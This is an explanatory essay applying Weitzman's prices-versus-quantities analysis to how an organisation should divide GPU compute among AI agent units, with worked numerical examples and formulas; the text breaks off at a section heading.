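# Charging for compute or granting quotas: prices versus quantities when an allocator cannot see what AI units need

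## The two rules and what the allocator does not know

An organisation that gives its work to many AI agents has to divide computing power ("compute") among them, and there is seldom enough for everyone. It can grant each agent or team a fixed amount, or it can set a price and let each use as much as seems worth the price. Economists call this choice "prices versus quantities". Martin Weitzman worked out in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) which rule loses less when whoever sets it has limited information. His argument applies to compute with little change.

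AI compute is measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour's use of a GPU, the kind of chip on which most AI models train and run. *AIProver* (2026), a paper on AI agents that translate mathematics into a machine-checkable language, reserved two GPUs for three days for its experiments, a total of 144 GPU-hours.

A *unit* is an AI agent, or a team of agents, that uses compute to do part of an organisation's work. The *allocator* is the person, office or program that sets the terms on which units get compute. Under a *quota*, the allocator grants a unit a fixed amount of compute for a period, free at the point of use. Under a *charge*, the allocator sets a price per GPU-hour in advance, and the unit may buy any amount at that price. The unit pays from an ordinary budget or in credits, which are internal money that the organisation issues to units for buying compute.

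Quotas are the older method. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (2025), which describes an auction for computing capacity inside Google, calls limits set by hand under fixed policies the traditional response when teams demand more than is available. According to *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026), Google's planners long assigned AI chips to teams once a quarter or half-year, and the split then stayed mostly fixed until the next round. Constantin (2026) reports in *Tokenminimizing* that Meta, Uber and AT&T now cap their employees' use of AI, which is effectively a quota.

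### Why a free GPU-hour has a cost

Once an organisation has bought a chip, or rented it for the year, using it for another hour adds little to the bill beyond electricity. The hour still has an *opportunity cost*, which is whatever the organisation gives up by not using it for something else. At Google, search, the cloud business and the AI researchers all want the same chips, as The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (2026) reports.

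Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, gave investors a rough measure of the same thing in January 2026. The company had split its new GPUs among its own Copilot products, its research staff and the customers of Azure, its cloud service. Hood said Azure's growth would have been over 40 per cent if all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters had gone to it. Her forecast for the following quarter was 37 to 38 per cent. Microsoft gave up cloud revenue by assigning GPUs to its researchers, even though it may not have charged them for the GPU-hours.

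If outsiders would rent the chips, the opportunity cost of using them is at least the rent. Rents for an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, vary a good deal with the contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* puts one-year contracts at $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) uses a reference rate of $1.87, taken from an online GPU marketplace in May 2026, while *AIProver* uses Amazon's September on-demand list price of $6.88.

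An organisation that could buy or sell any amount of compute at one market price would face a flat opportunity cost, equal to that price. Often it can't. SemiAnalysis found no on-demand capacity for any type of GPU left to rent in early 2026. An organisation with a roughly fixed stock of chips has to take each extra GPU-hour for one unit from some other use. The first hours displace the least valuable work, perhaps a batch job that could wait for the weekend, and later hours displace more valuable work. So the *opportunity-cost curve*, which gives what the organisation forgoes for one more GPU-hour, rises with the amount the unit uses.

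### One unit, two curves

The other side is the *marginal-value curve*, which shows how much the organisation gains when a unit gets one more GPU-hour. "Marginal" refers to the value of the next hour, not the average hour. A sensible unit runs its most useful jobs first, so each further hour is worth a little less than the one before.

Take one unit, and let q be the amount of compute it draws, in thousand GPU-hours a week. Both curves are straight lines, in dollars per GPU-hour:

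marginal value = 10 + η − 0.05q

opportunity cost = 2 + 0.03q

The numbers are invented, though the resulting costs of a few dollars an hour are within the range of H100 rental prices. Each additional thousand GPU-hours lowers the marginal value by five cents (the slope b) and raises the opportunity cost by three cents (the slope d). The term η (eta) represents how useful compute is to this unit in a given week. It is +2 in a strong week, when the unit has a promising line of work, and −2 in a weak one. Strong and weak weeks are equally likely. The value of η shifts the whole marginal-value line up or down by two dollars without changing its slope.

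Variance measures how widely a quantity like η scatters. It is the average of the squared distances from the mean. Here the mean is zero and η is two dollars away from it every week, so the variance is 4.

With no rule at all, a unit that pays nothing would keep using compute until another hour was worth nothing to it. It would use 240 thousand GPU-hours in a strong week and 160 thousand in a weak one. The last hour would cost the organisation $9.20 in forgone work in a strong week and $6.80 in a weak one. Similar overuse happens in offices without controls. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) mentions a student who accidentally used up a course's whole budget of tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI providers bill.

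A unit's *true need* is the amount of compute at which its marginal value equals the opportunity cost, which is where the two lines cross. Its allocation should stop there because any further hours would be worth more elsewhere. The true need is 125 thousand GPU-hours in a strong week (where 12 − 0.05q = 2 + 0.03q) and 75 thousand in a weak one. Because this definition takes other users into account, a unit could do something useful with its hundred-thousandth hour in a weak week and still not need it.

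### Too much compute, idle or busy

*Excess holding* is compute that a unit holds beyond its true need. Suppose the unit has a quota of 100 thousand GPU-hours and the week turns out weak, leaving it with 25 thousand hours too many. The unit will still use them all, because even the last hour is worth $3 to its work, but the organisation gives up $5 elsewhere for that hour. The allocator's dashboard would show every chip busy. Hours would sit idle only if the quota went above 160 thousand, where the unit runs out of things to do.

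A figure for idle chips therefore understates the problem. Sivan and colleagues report that under the old fixed assignments, jobs occupied an average of 75% of the chips in a large pool at Google, leaving a quarter idle. But an average of 33.5% of the chips were running "opportunistic" jobs, which use leftover chips without any ranking by company priority, much as if the chips had been handed out at random. Some of that work was surely worthwhile, but the occupancy figure alone can't show how much.

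A unit's true need can include idle chips, because the unit may keep some capacity in reserve for a surge in demand. As with chips in use, the reserve counts as need if it is worth at least as much as the best other use of those chips.

*Hoarding* is excess holding that a unit seeks or keeps by choice, for instance by asking for 125 thousand hours when it knows the week is weak, or by refusing to hand back hours it could release. A unit isn't hoarding if its allocator guessed too high and it has no way to return the surplus. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. SemiAnalysis reports that customers with on-demand GPUs would not give them up in early 2026 even as prices rose. That looks like hoarding, but customers with a real use for every chip would have done the same. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* gives clearer evidence of excess,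 with brokers describing start-ups that appear to have committed to more servers than they can use. But overoptimism explains that surplus just as well as hoarding does.

### The same result when nothing is hidden

Suppose the allocator can see η at the start of each week. In a strong week, it can either grant a quota of 125 thousand GPU-hours, which is the true need, or set a charge of $5.75 per GPU-hour, where the two lines cross. Under the charge, the unit draws hours as long as another one is worth more than $5.75, so it also stops at 125 thousand. In a weak week, a quota of 75 thousand and a charge of $4.25 likewise lead to the same use.

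The match holds even if the allocator hasn't picked the best amount. Because the marginal-value line slopes downward, each amount corresponds to exactly one price, so for any quota there is a charge that would lead the unit to use the same amount. If the line were flat, a charge at its height would leave the unit indifferent among many amounts, and the match would fail. At $5.75 the unit pays about $719,000 in a strong week, but it pays its own organisation, so the organisation's total is unchanged.

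Weitzman states this equivalence near the start of his paper and uses it to argue against a common belief among economists that prices save on information. An allocator has to know both curves to set the right price, $5.75, just as it does to set the right quantity, 125 thousand. Leaving aside practical matters such as the cost of metering, if one rule does better than the other, it must be because of what the allocator doesn't know.

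### What each side knows

Sivan and colleagues write that those who allocate chips across Google know the company's goals but often lack detailed insight into how urgent each request is, how much it will use and how it ranks against the others. The engineering teams know their own workloads well but lack the wider view needed to weigh them against other teams'. In terms of the two curves, the unit knows its marginal value and the allocator knows the opportunity cost.

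Weitzman set his problem in a similar place, a "large economic organization", which may be a whole economy. He offered pollution as one example among "a great many", though readers now mostly meet his argument in debates over pollution taxes and emission limits. He asked whether the organisation's centre should control an activity by direct command or by transfer prices, the prices at which one part of an organisation supplies another. Management scholars had already studied part of this question. *Control in Large Organizations*, which covers corporations, government budgets and whole economies together, defines control as choosing operating rules for an organisation's members and rules to enforce them, and it treats uncertainty and unequal information as central to the problem.

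In the main part of Weitzman's model, the better-informed parties are producers. A firm makes an amount q of some good and knows the cost better than the centre does, while the centre knows what the good is worth to everyone. With compute, the better-informed party is a user. Weitzman adapts the model to users in his closing footnote, which considers how to share out a scarce good in fixed supply, such as gasoline. He treats each user's benefit as a negative cost, and the centre's benefit function becomes the loss from having too much or too little of the good left for other purposes. The algebra still works because it just requires that the individual party knows one function best and only the centre can know the other.

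| In the 1974 model | With compute |
|---|---|
| Centre | Allocator |
| Producing firm | Unit |
| Output q | GPU-hours drawn, q |
| Production cost, which the firm knows best | The value of compute in the unit's hands, with a minus sign |
| Benefit of the good, which only the centre can know | The opportunity cost of compute, with a minus sign |
| Price that the firm receives | Charge that the unit pays |
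| Slope of marginal cost | b |
| Slope of marginal benefit, without its minus sign | d |

The minus signs reverse the direction of the response, because a unit uses less compute when the charge rises, whereas a firm produces more when the price rises. Weitzman writes θ for the centre's uncertainty about costs and η for its uncertainty about benefits, so the η in the compute example corresponds to his θ. He also warns in his footnote that the centre's curve is especially hard to determine when the good is scarce and fixed in supply, which applies fully to compute. But the example assumes that the allocator has the opportunity-cost curve right.

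### The best quota and the best charge

The allocator knows that strong and weak weeks are equally likely and has to choose before it learns which has come. Ideally it would announce a schedule that sets the price at $5.75 if the week is strong and $4.25 if it is weak. Weitzman rules out such schedules because they are too expensive to draw up and too hard to follow, and often only the producer ever learns which case has arisen. An allocator would likewise have to rely on the unit's own report of η. Weitzman therefore compares the best single price with the best single quantity. He concedes that there is no deep reason to consider only these two, but they are simple and organisations already use them. The comparison also assumes that the rule stays in force for a while, which in the example is a week. If the allocator could revise the rule continually and units responded at once, the choice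 between a price and a quantity would hardly matter.

To choose the quota, the allocator sets the average marginal value equal to the opportunity cost, since the two values of η cancel out. The lines 10 − 0.05q and 2 + 0.03q cross at q = 100, so the best quota is 100 thousand GPU-hours, enough to run about 600 GPUs around the clock for a week.

For the charge, the allocator has to work out how the unit will respond. At a charge of p dollars the unit draws until its marginal value has fallen to p, which gives

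q = 20 × (10 + η − p).

Raising the charge p by one cent cuts the unit's draw by 200 GPU-hours, whether the week is strong or weak. The organisation loses the value of those hours, which at the margin equals p, and saves their opportunity cost. The best charge makes this loss and saving equal on average. At $5 the unit draws 140 thousand GPU-hours in a strong week and 60 thousand in a weak one. The opportunity cost of the last hour is then $6.20 in the strong week and $3.80 in the weak one, which averages to $5, so $5 is the best charge.

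Both rules lead to 100 thousand GPU-hours on average, but neither matches the unit's need in any week. The quota leaves the unit 25 thousand hours short in a strong week and gives it 25 thousand too many in a weak one. Under the charge, the unit overreacts. It takes 15 thousand hours too many in a strong week, because the $5 charge is less than those hours cost the organisation, and 15 thousand too few in a weak week.

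## How the slopes of the two curves decide

In the running example, the charge comes closer than the quota to the unit's true need, but only because of the slopes of the two curves. If the opportunity cost rose faster, the same $5 charge would do much worse than the same quota.

### What a miss costs

Under the quota, the unit has 100 thousand GPU-hours but needs 125 thousand in a strong week. The next hour would be worth $7 to its work and would cost the organisation $5 elsewhere, so withholding it loses $2. Each hour after that loses a little less, because the value falls while the opportunity cost rises, and the loss reaches zero at 125 thousand hours. On a graph, these losses form a triangle 25 thousand hours wide and $2 high, with an area of $25,000. In a weak week, the last hour of the quota is worth $3 and costs $5, and the surplus of 25 thousand hours loses another $25,000.

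Under the charge, the last hour the unit draws in a strong week is worth $5 and costs $6.20. The loss is the area of a triangle 15,000 hours wide and $1.20 high, which is $9,000. The loss in a weak week is again the same.

The height of each triangle is its width times b + d, which is eight cents per thousand hours. A miss of m thousand hours therefore costs ½(b + d)m² thousand dollars, so a miss twice as large costs four times as much.

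An allocator who could see η would earn the organisation an average of $425,000 a week from this unit, measured as the value of its work minus the opportunity cost. The quota earns $400,000 and the charge $416,000. The *advantage of prices*, written Δ (delta), is the expected gain from the best charge minus the expected gain from the best quota, which here is $16,000 a week.

### The formula

Both average lines pass through $5 at 100 thousand GPU-hours. Let x be the number of thousand GPU-hours the unit draws above 100 thousand (negative if it draws fewer). Then

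marginal value = 5 + η − bx

opportunity cost = 5 + dx

The true need is where the two are equal, at x = η/(b + d). The quota keeps x at zero, so it misses by

η/(b + d).

Under the $5 charge the unit draws until its marginal value has fallen to $5, which happens at x = η/b. It goes past its true need by

η/b − η/(b + d) = ηd/(b(b + d)).

The unit overreacts because only b holds it back, whereas the right response depends on both slopes.

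Putting each miss into ½(b + d)m² and averaging over the weeks replaces η² with its average, the variance σ² (which is 4 in the example):

quota's expected loss = σ²/(2(b + d))

charge's expected loss = σ²d²/(2b²(b + d))

The advantage of prices is the first loss minus the second. The difference has b² − d² on top, which equals (b − d)(b + d), so the factor b + d cancels and leaves

Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²).

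With the example's numbers, this is 4 × 0.02/0.005 = 16, or $16,000. A charge does better than a quota when b is greater than d, that is, when compute's value to the unit falls faster than the opportunity cost rises.

This is equation (20) of Weitzman's paper, which he calls its fundamental result, in other letters. He writes

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″),

where C″ is the slope of the firm's marginal cost and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, a negative number. Substituting b for C″ and −d for B″ gives the compute version.

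Weitzman's two terms separate the gain from a charge from the loss it causes. Compared with the quota, the charge lets the unit use 40 thousand extra hours in a strong week, which add $240,000 of value. In a weak week, the unit gives up 40 thousand hours that would have added only $160,000. The gain is $80,000 over the two weeks, or $40,000 a week, which matches the term σ²/(2b). But the extra hours displace $224,000 of other work in the strong week, and the hours released in the weak week restore only $176,000. This loss averages $24,000 a week, which is the term σ²d/(2b²), and subtracting it from the gain leaves the $16,000.

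More uncertainty about η increases whichever advantage prices or quantities already have but never reverses it, because σ² multiplies the whole expression. The formula is exact for straight lines. For other curves, Weitzman offers it as a good approximation near the planned amount, provided the uncertainty is small.

### When the opportunity cost rises faster

Now suppose the opportunity cost is still $5 at 100 thousand GPU-hours but rises by 15 cents with each further thousand, five times as fast as before. The unit's own curve hasn't changed, so under a $5 charge it draws the same hours as before. The best single charge is still $5, and the best quota is still 100 thousand hours. But the true need now moves by only 10 thousand hours either way, because a strong week's extra work would soon displace much more valuable work elsewhere.

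| | Opportunity cost rises slowly (d = 0.03) | Opportunity cost rises fast (d = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| True need, weak or strong week (thousand GPU-hours) | 75 or 125 | 90 or 110 |
| Use under the quota | 100 | 100 |
| Use under the $5 charge | 60 or 140 | 60 or 140 |
| Quota's loss per week | $25,000 | $10,000 |
| Charge's loss per week | $9,000 | $90,000 |
| Advantage of prices, Δ | $16,000 | −$80,000 |
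| Average excess holding under the quota | 12.5 | 5 |
| Average excess holding under the charge | 7.5 | 15 |

The quota performs better, and the charge performs ten times worse. In a strong week, the unit pays $5 for its last hour of compute, which costs the organisation $11.

The straight line is slightly wrong at its low end. At 60 thousand hours it gives an opportunity cost of minus $1, which implausibly implies that freeing a chip does harm. Replacing the line's negative values with zero reduces the charge's average loss from $90,000 to about $88,000.

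### Excess holding follows the same ratio

The last two rows of the table are relevant to hoarding. Each average is half the size of the miss because each rule leaves an excess in only one of the two kinds of week.

Dividing the charge's miss by the quota's gives d/b whatever the value of η. The ratio of average excess holding is therefore d/b as well: 0.6 in the first case and 3 in the second. Hoarding is part of excess holding, so when the errors are symmetric, the comparison of slopes that decides which rule loses less money also decides which leaves less room for hoarding. (For the averages alone, it is enough that the errors cancel out over time. If they are lopsided, say with rare but huge surges, the *cost* of the excess can rank the rules differently.)

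Excess compute is easier to find under a quota, because it is held by a unit with a slow week, which is where an auditor would look first. Under a charge, the excess goes to a busy unit that pays for every hour, so nothing in its accounts looks odd. To identify the excess, the allocator would have to know what those hours were worth to everyone else.

### Uncertainty in dollars and in GPU-hours

Suppose the benefit a unit gets from each extra chip falls steeply, perhaps because its model needs a certain number of chips to run, so that losing a few does serious harm and gaining a few hardly helps. Should the allocator charge the unit for compute or give it a quota?

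The formula seems to imply that the choice between a price and a quota makes little difference. If b is ten times larger, at 0.5, and everything else matches the first case, Δ drops from $16,000 to under $4,000. Weitzman reads his equation this way too. He says that if a firm's marginal cost rises very steeply around the planned output, as it does at fixed capacity, output will be almost the same under either rule, and other considerations should decide between them.

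But σ measures uncertainty in dollars, as an error about what an hour is worth. The allocator's uncertainty can equally be put in GPU-hours. Let s be the typical error about how much the unit would draw at a given price. Since a dollar's shift in value moves the draw by 1/b, s equals σ/b, which is 40 thousand hours in the example. Substituting gives

Δ = s²(b − d)/2.

The case for charging now looks strong when needs are steep. If s stays at 40 thousand hours while b rises to 0.5, Δ becomes $376,000 a week.

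Both statements are correct, but they describe different kinds of uncertainty. In the first, the allocator knows the unit's needs to within a few thousand hours, because the line is so steep that a $2 shift in value changes the unit's draw by only 4 thousand hours. A quota and a charge will both be about right. In the second, the allocator knows that the unit needs some definite amount, but not whether it is nearer 60 thousand hours or 140 thousand. A quota set in the middle would leave the unit either far short of hours it badly needs or with many it can barely use, whereas a charge lets the unit choose the right amount itself.

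So a team's need for a fixed amount of compute is a reason for a quota only if the manager knows that amount. The Google planners whom Sivan and colleagues describe lacked insight into both how urgent a request was and how much it would use, so neither version of the formula is the natural choice for compute.

### Ball bearings and the kink at capacity

Straight-line curves leave out the case Weitzman thought most favourable to quantities. His example is a specialised ball bearing made inside General Motors, or inside Soviet industry, that nobody can quickly buy elsewhere. If production falls short, the loss is much more than the value of the missing bearings, because the machines and materials meant to go with them stand idle along the line. If production runs over, the surplus goes into storage. The value of one more bearing therefore drops abruptly at the planned amount, and the benefit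 curve has a *kink* there. Weitzman concludes that quantities are better signals where work demands close coordination.

Large training runs put a similar kink in the opportunity cost of compute. Many of them need all their chips at once, so if other work still occupies some of the chips, the rest sit idle. *Efficient Pre-Training of LLMs via Topology-Aware Communication Alignment* (2025) describes Arnold, a scheduler designed to prevent this, and tests part of it in a simulator that replays records of real jobs. At 18:00 Arnold receives notice that a training run needing more than 1,200 nodes (servers that hold the chips) will arrive at 22:00. It stops placing long jobs on the nodes it has reserved and fills the gaps with jobs it predicts will finish in time. By 22:00 almost no other work is left on those nodes, but in the meantime the share of the cluster's nodes running jobs falls from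 0.9 to below 0.5. An operator who accepts that much idle hardware must expect a larger loss from a late or broken start.

Suppose the first 100 thousand hours used by the unit with the slope of 0.05 displace only batch work worth $2 an hour, while each further hour takes nodes from a training run and costs $12. The hundred-thousandth hour is worth $7 to the unit in a strong week and $3 in a weak one. Both figures lie between $2 and $12, so the true need is 100 thousand hours every week, and a quota of that size is right.

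No single charge does nearly as well. At $5, the unit would take 40 thousand hours from the training run in every strong week. The best charge is $7, which protects the run but cuts the unit to 20 thousand hours in a weak week. The organisation then loses $240,000 in each weak week, or $120,000 a week on average. Neither rule leads to excess holding, so an allocator who watched only for hoarding would find nothing wrong with the charge.

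Weitzman adds that keeping a stock of spare bearings moves the kink but doesn't remove it. A reserve of spare chips does the same, although nobody can store unused GPU-hours for later.

### Rented capacity and full clusters

The slopes depend more on circumstances than on the hardware. At one extreme, an organisation can rent or sublet any amount of compute at a going rate, so d is zero. Weitzman calls this complete openness. If the going rate were $5, a $5 charge would lead the unit in the example to hold exactly the compute it needs every week, with no excess, and the quota would be $40,000 a week worse than the charge.

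The allocator still has to find out the going rate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of actual H100 transactions stood at $2.74 per GPU-hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. The right charge is the rate the organisation itself could get. That rate also changes. Scott's *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%* (2026) reports that the cloud provider Nebius announced in late September that it would raise its on-demand rates for four types of Nvidia GPU by between 17 and 21 per cent on 1 October.

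A stale rate adds the same loss under a quota as under a charge, so it is a weaker objection to charging than it seems. If the outside price rose from $5 to $6 and the allocator did not notice, the charge would lose $10,000 a week. The quota, also set for a price of $5, would lose the same amount on top of its existing losses. Weitzman shows that errors about the level of the centre's own curve hurt both rules equally, and so drop out of Δ, provided the errors are unrelated to the other party's needs. If rents rise in the same weeks that the unit has promising work, perhaps because a new technique has every laboratory running the same experiments, a unit facing the charge will tend to draw more hours just when they are most expensive. That counts against charging even when d is zero.

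A nearly full cluster with no outside supply is at the other extreme. Its opportunity cost climbs quickly because little unimportant work is left to displace. This is the second case in the table, or the kinked example if the important work comes in one block. When the same cluster is half empty over a holiday, its opportunity cost is low and almost flat. If the unit in the kinked example had room for 200 thousand hours instead of 100 thousand, a $2 charge would be right every week.

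How steep the curve gets in a full cluster also depends on how the shortage is spread among users. In his closing footnote about gasoline, Weitzman notes that the losses may be very great if a shortage leaves some people with none at all, while an evenly spread shortage does less harm. In a cluster, the scheduling software determines how the shortage is spread. Slowing twenty jobs by 5 per cent is usually a nuisance, while stopping one job that a customer is waiting for is more serious, although the number of GPU-hours lost may be the same.

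### Large runs and small experiments

Within one organisation, the unit's own slope b varies with the kind of work. *SAKURAONE* (2026) analyses the jobs on a cluster that a single organisation used to develop language models. Small jobs far outnumbered large ones, but large jobs took up most of the occupied chip time. The large jobs were mainly continued pretraining (further general training of an existing model) and kept their chips busy, with a median utilisation of 98.4 per cent for jobs on 17 to 32 nodes. Small jobs ran their GPUs at below 20 per cent utilisation most of the time.

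Utilisation doesn't measure value, but the pattern suggests where each rule is useful. A large run has steep needs around a known number of chips, because its engineers have planned that number in advance. The allocator's error s is therefore small, and a charge adds little. The run needs a guarantee that all the chips will be available together, which an hourly price doesn't provide.

Charging for such a run can also make demand change abruptly. Say a run needs 100,000 GPU-hours and is worth $600,000 if it finishes and nothing otherwise. At $5.90 an hour the unit buys all of them, and at $6.10 it buys none. Weitzman assumes away such all-or-nothing value, and he notes that without this assumption there may be no price that leads to a given amount. If the engineers can re-plan the run for fewer chips and a longer schedule, its value changes more gradually with the compute it gets, and the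 standard analysis applies again.

The small jobs are harder for an allocator to judge because there are many of them, their value changes from day to day, and only the person running the job knows whether a half-idle GPU is worth keeping. Their s is large compared with the total, so the choice of rule matters more, but which rule is better still depends on the slopes.

### Work that can wait

Much AI work can stop and resume. *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that training runs in long repeated cycles, with natural pause points at the *checkpoints* where the system saves its state. A scheduler can suspend a job there and restart it later without spoiling the result. Interest in this flexibility comes mostly from electricity supply. *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (2025) describes a trial in Phoenix, Arizona, that tested whether AI work is flexible enough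 to help a strained power grid. *To Defer or To Shift?* (2026) reports that the data centre in the trial cut its power use by 25 per cent for three hours at peak demand and still met its service guarantees.

Three hours is a short time, and saving power isn't the same as saving GPU-hours. But the trial does show that some of the work on a busy cluster can wait with little harm. Whether this supports charging in general depends on whose work can wait.

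If the work that a unit displaces can wait, the organisation gives up less for each extra hour, and the opportunity-cost curve is flatter. Halving d in the first case, from 0.03 to 0.015, raises the advantage of prices from $16,000 to $28,000 a week. If the unit's own experiments can wait, an hour next week is nearly as good as an hour this week, so the unit's value curve is flatter. A small change in the unit's prospects, or in the charge, then moves a lot of work from one week to another. Halving b from 0.05 to 0.025, with d back at 0.03, turns the $16,000 advantage of prices into a disadvantage of the same size. Under the $5 charge, the unit would now draw 180 thousand hours in a strong week and 20 thousand in a weak one.

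Experiments that can wait are therefore good for a unit that pays a charge to share a cluster with, but when a group of them faces a fixed charge, their compute use can vary wildly. If they share a cluster with work that can't wait, a quota suits them better.

### Weeks and years

Weitzman expected the centre's curve to flatten over time, because an organisation can eventually find substitutes and outside suppliers. Anthropic's accounts show why time matters for compute. The company, which makes the AI model Claude, said in a filing with the US securities regulator that compute bought under short-term commitments "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year deals (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It attributed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to those short-term purchases, and it plans to replace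 them with cheaper long-term capacity.

An organisation that runs short this month pays extra for each additional hour of compute, if it can find any, so its opportunity-cost curve steps upward where its own capacity ends. Over several years, it can contract for more at the long-term rate. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports contracts lasting from one to 20 years, and further capacity that will start only between 2028 and 2031.

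Being able to run work on different kinds of chip can flatten the curve sooner. Forlini also describes software that Anthropic built to place its workloads across four kinds of chip from different suppliers. When one unit takes more Nvidia GPUs, such software can move other work to Google's or Amazon's chips instead of dropping it. Without it, the organisation has several small clusters that can each fill up separately.

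The unit's curve changes with time too, which Weitzman doesn't discuss at this point. Given a year, a team can make its code more efficient or switch to a smaller model, so it responds more to a price than it could within a week, which makes b smaller as well. A longer horizon favours charging only if the opportunity cost flattens faster than the unit's value. It surely would with a competitive rental market, because d would be close to zero, but it may not for an organisation that can't add to its chips for two years.

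### Do prices go badly wrong more often?

After examining his formula, Weitzman warned that prices can be "a disastrous choice of instrument far more often than quantities can". The disadvantage of prices grows without limit if the centre's curve becomes very steep or the other party's becomes very flat. The advantage of prices grows without limit only if both curves become nearly flat and the centre's stays flatter. He thought planners who don't know the slopes well would often prefer quantities to avoid the worst mistakes.

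With compute, even the worst losses have limits. However steeply the opportunity cost rises, the organisation never gives up more for an hour than the price of renting a replacement, if there is one to rent. If the opportunity cost in the example jumped at 100 thousand hours from zero to $8, the price of outside capacity, the best charge would lose about $110,000 a week and the quota would lose nothing. That loss is larger than any in the table, but not a ruinous one. The limit disappears when there is nothing to rent, as SemiAnalysis found in early 2026, and clusters are also fullest during such shortages.

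The other danger is a unit with nearly flat value, such as one that can always run another thousand attempts at a problem with about the same chance of success. Under a charge, it takes as many hours as it can when an hour is worth more than the price, and none when it is worth less. The size of the resulting loss depends on how many hours it can get. Suppose every hour is worth $7 to the unit in strong weeks and $3 in weak ones, with the original opportunity cost. If the cluster can physically supply the unit with at most 200 thousand hours, the $5 charge does better than the quota by $50,000 a week. If the limit is 300 thousand, the quota does better by $75,000 a week. With no ceiling, the losses under the charge would be unlimited. Real clusters always have a ceiling, although in a large one it may be far too high to help.

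The warning also depends on measuring the uncertainty in dollars. When it is measured in GPU-hours, Δ = s²(b − d)/2, and the two slopes count equally in opposite directions. A quota can then be as disastrous as a charge if needs are very steep and the allocator doesn't know where they lie, as with a team that can do nothing below some number of chips that it alone knows. Weitzman's "far more often" holds for planners who know roughly how much is needed but are unsure of its value. Quotas are no safer than charges for an allocator who has no idea how many chips a project takes. Weitzman also argues in a footnote that uncertainty about the unit's slope itself counts against prices, and this argument holds under either measure.

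In *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation*, Kang (2026) considers a version of Weitzman's problem in which a regulator wants an industry to cut back something harmful. Each unit of reduction brings the same benefit, so the equivalent of d is zero and Weitzman's formula would favour a price. But the regulator knows only the average size of that benefit, not how it varies with the industry's costs, and judges every policy by its worst possible outcome. Kang proves that the best policy is then a fixed quantity, even if the regulator can use any schedule of payments, because any scheme that lets the industry cut back less in some circumstances risks doing so when reduction matters most.

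For compute, the corresponding fear is that hours are most valuable elsewhere in the weeks when the unit draws most. Kang also shows that a uniform price is best instead if the regulator knows that reductions tend to be cheap when they are most valuable. An allocator is in the same position if it knows that the unit's busy weeks tend to fall when everyone else is slack. Kang stresses that the result covers only regulators who have little information and want to protect themselves against the worst case. An allocator with a year of usage logs can check whether a unit's busy weeks coincide with the rest of the cluster's, so it has less reason to assume the worst.

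## Errors about needs, and who makes them

The allocator in the running example doesn't know whether the week will be strong or weak, but it knows everything else, and the unit knows its own needs exactly. Real allocators get averages wrong too, and AI agents are poor judges of how much compute a task will take. Some of these errors do equal harm under a charge and a quota, while others can change which of the two works better.

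### Wrong on average

Misjudging the level of the opportunity cost adds the same loss under either rule, as with the stale rental rate. It also adds the same excess holding. In the example, the average rises by 6.25 thousand hours under both rules if an hour costs the organisation a dollar more than the allocator thinks.

Mistakes about the unit's own curve do change Δ. Say an hour of compute is worth m dollars more to the unit than the allocator thinks (or less, if m is negative). The quota and the charge both stay where the wrong estimate put them, and m + η takes the place of η in the earlier algebra. This gives

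Δ = (σ² + m²)(b − d)/(2b²).

A constant mistake therefore has the same effect as extra variance. An error of $2 in either direction doubles the charge's advantage over the quota to $32,000 a week. If the opportunity cost rises fast (d = 0.15), the quota has the advantage, and the same error doubles it to $160,000 a week.

Excess holding depends heavily on the direction of the mistake. The table uses the original slopes and gives all amounts in thousands of GPU-hours.

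| | Allocator is right on average | Allocator overestimates the value by $2 | Allocator underestimates the value by $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True need, weak or strong week | 75 or 125 | 50 or 100 | 100 or 150 |
| Use under the quota | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Use under the $5 charge | 60 or 140 | 20 or 100 | 100 or 180 |
| Average excess under the quota | 12.5 | 25 | 0 |
| Average excess under the charge | 7.5 | 0 | 15 |

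An allocator that overestimates needs sets a quota that leaves a unit with 50 thousand spare hours in a weak week, which the unit wouldn't buy if it had to pay for them. An allocator that underestimates needs sets a quota with no spare hours, and the loss is undone work. If it charges instead, it sets the charge too low for such a productive unit, which then takes 30 thousand hours too many in a strong week. An auditor who looks only for excess compute will therefore blame quotas where planners overestimate needs and charges where they underestimate them, although charging loses less money in both cases.

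### Needs that rise when compute is dear

Errors about the opportunity cost cancel out only if they have nothing to do with the unit's needs. *Covariance* measures such a link. It is the average product of two quantities' distances from their means, and it is positive if they tend to be high at the same time. Let cov be the covariance between η and the level of the opportunity cost. Weitzman gives the corrected formula in a footnote, which for compute becomes

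Δ = σ²(b − d)/(2b²) − cov/b.

In the example, the last term is 20 × cov thousand dollars, so a covariance of 0.8 removes the charge's whole lead.

A small swing in costs is enough to make the two rules equally bad. Suppose every hour costs the organisation 40 cents more than usual in strong weeks and 40 cents less in weak ones, so the covariance is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. With these costs, the true need is 120 thousand hours in a strong week and 80 thousand in a weak one. The quota of 100 thousand is wrong by 20 thousand hours every week. Under the $5 charge the unit still draws 140 or 60 thousand, which is also wrong by 20 thousand, so both rules lose $16,000 a week.

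A weaker link between strong weeks and high cost has the same effect if the cost varies more. If it swings by a dollar either way, it need only be high in 70 per cent of strong weeks and low in 70 per cent of weak ones. If a unit's strong weeks instead come when compute is 40 cents cheaper, the charge's lead rises to $32,000.

Positive covariance seems more likely within one organisation, because in a shared cluster the opportunity cost of one team's compute is the other teams' needs, and the teams' busy weeks can coincide. The same problem arises with greenhouse gases. In *Prices versus Quantities Revisited*, Berreby, Wang and Wang (2021) modelled lasting changes in the cost of cutting a pollutant that builds up over time. They found that these changes, which shift both curves together, matter as much to the ranking of prices and quantities as the ratio of the slopes.

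### Units that respond unpredictably

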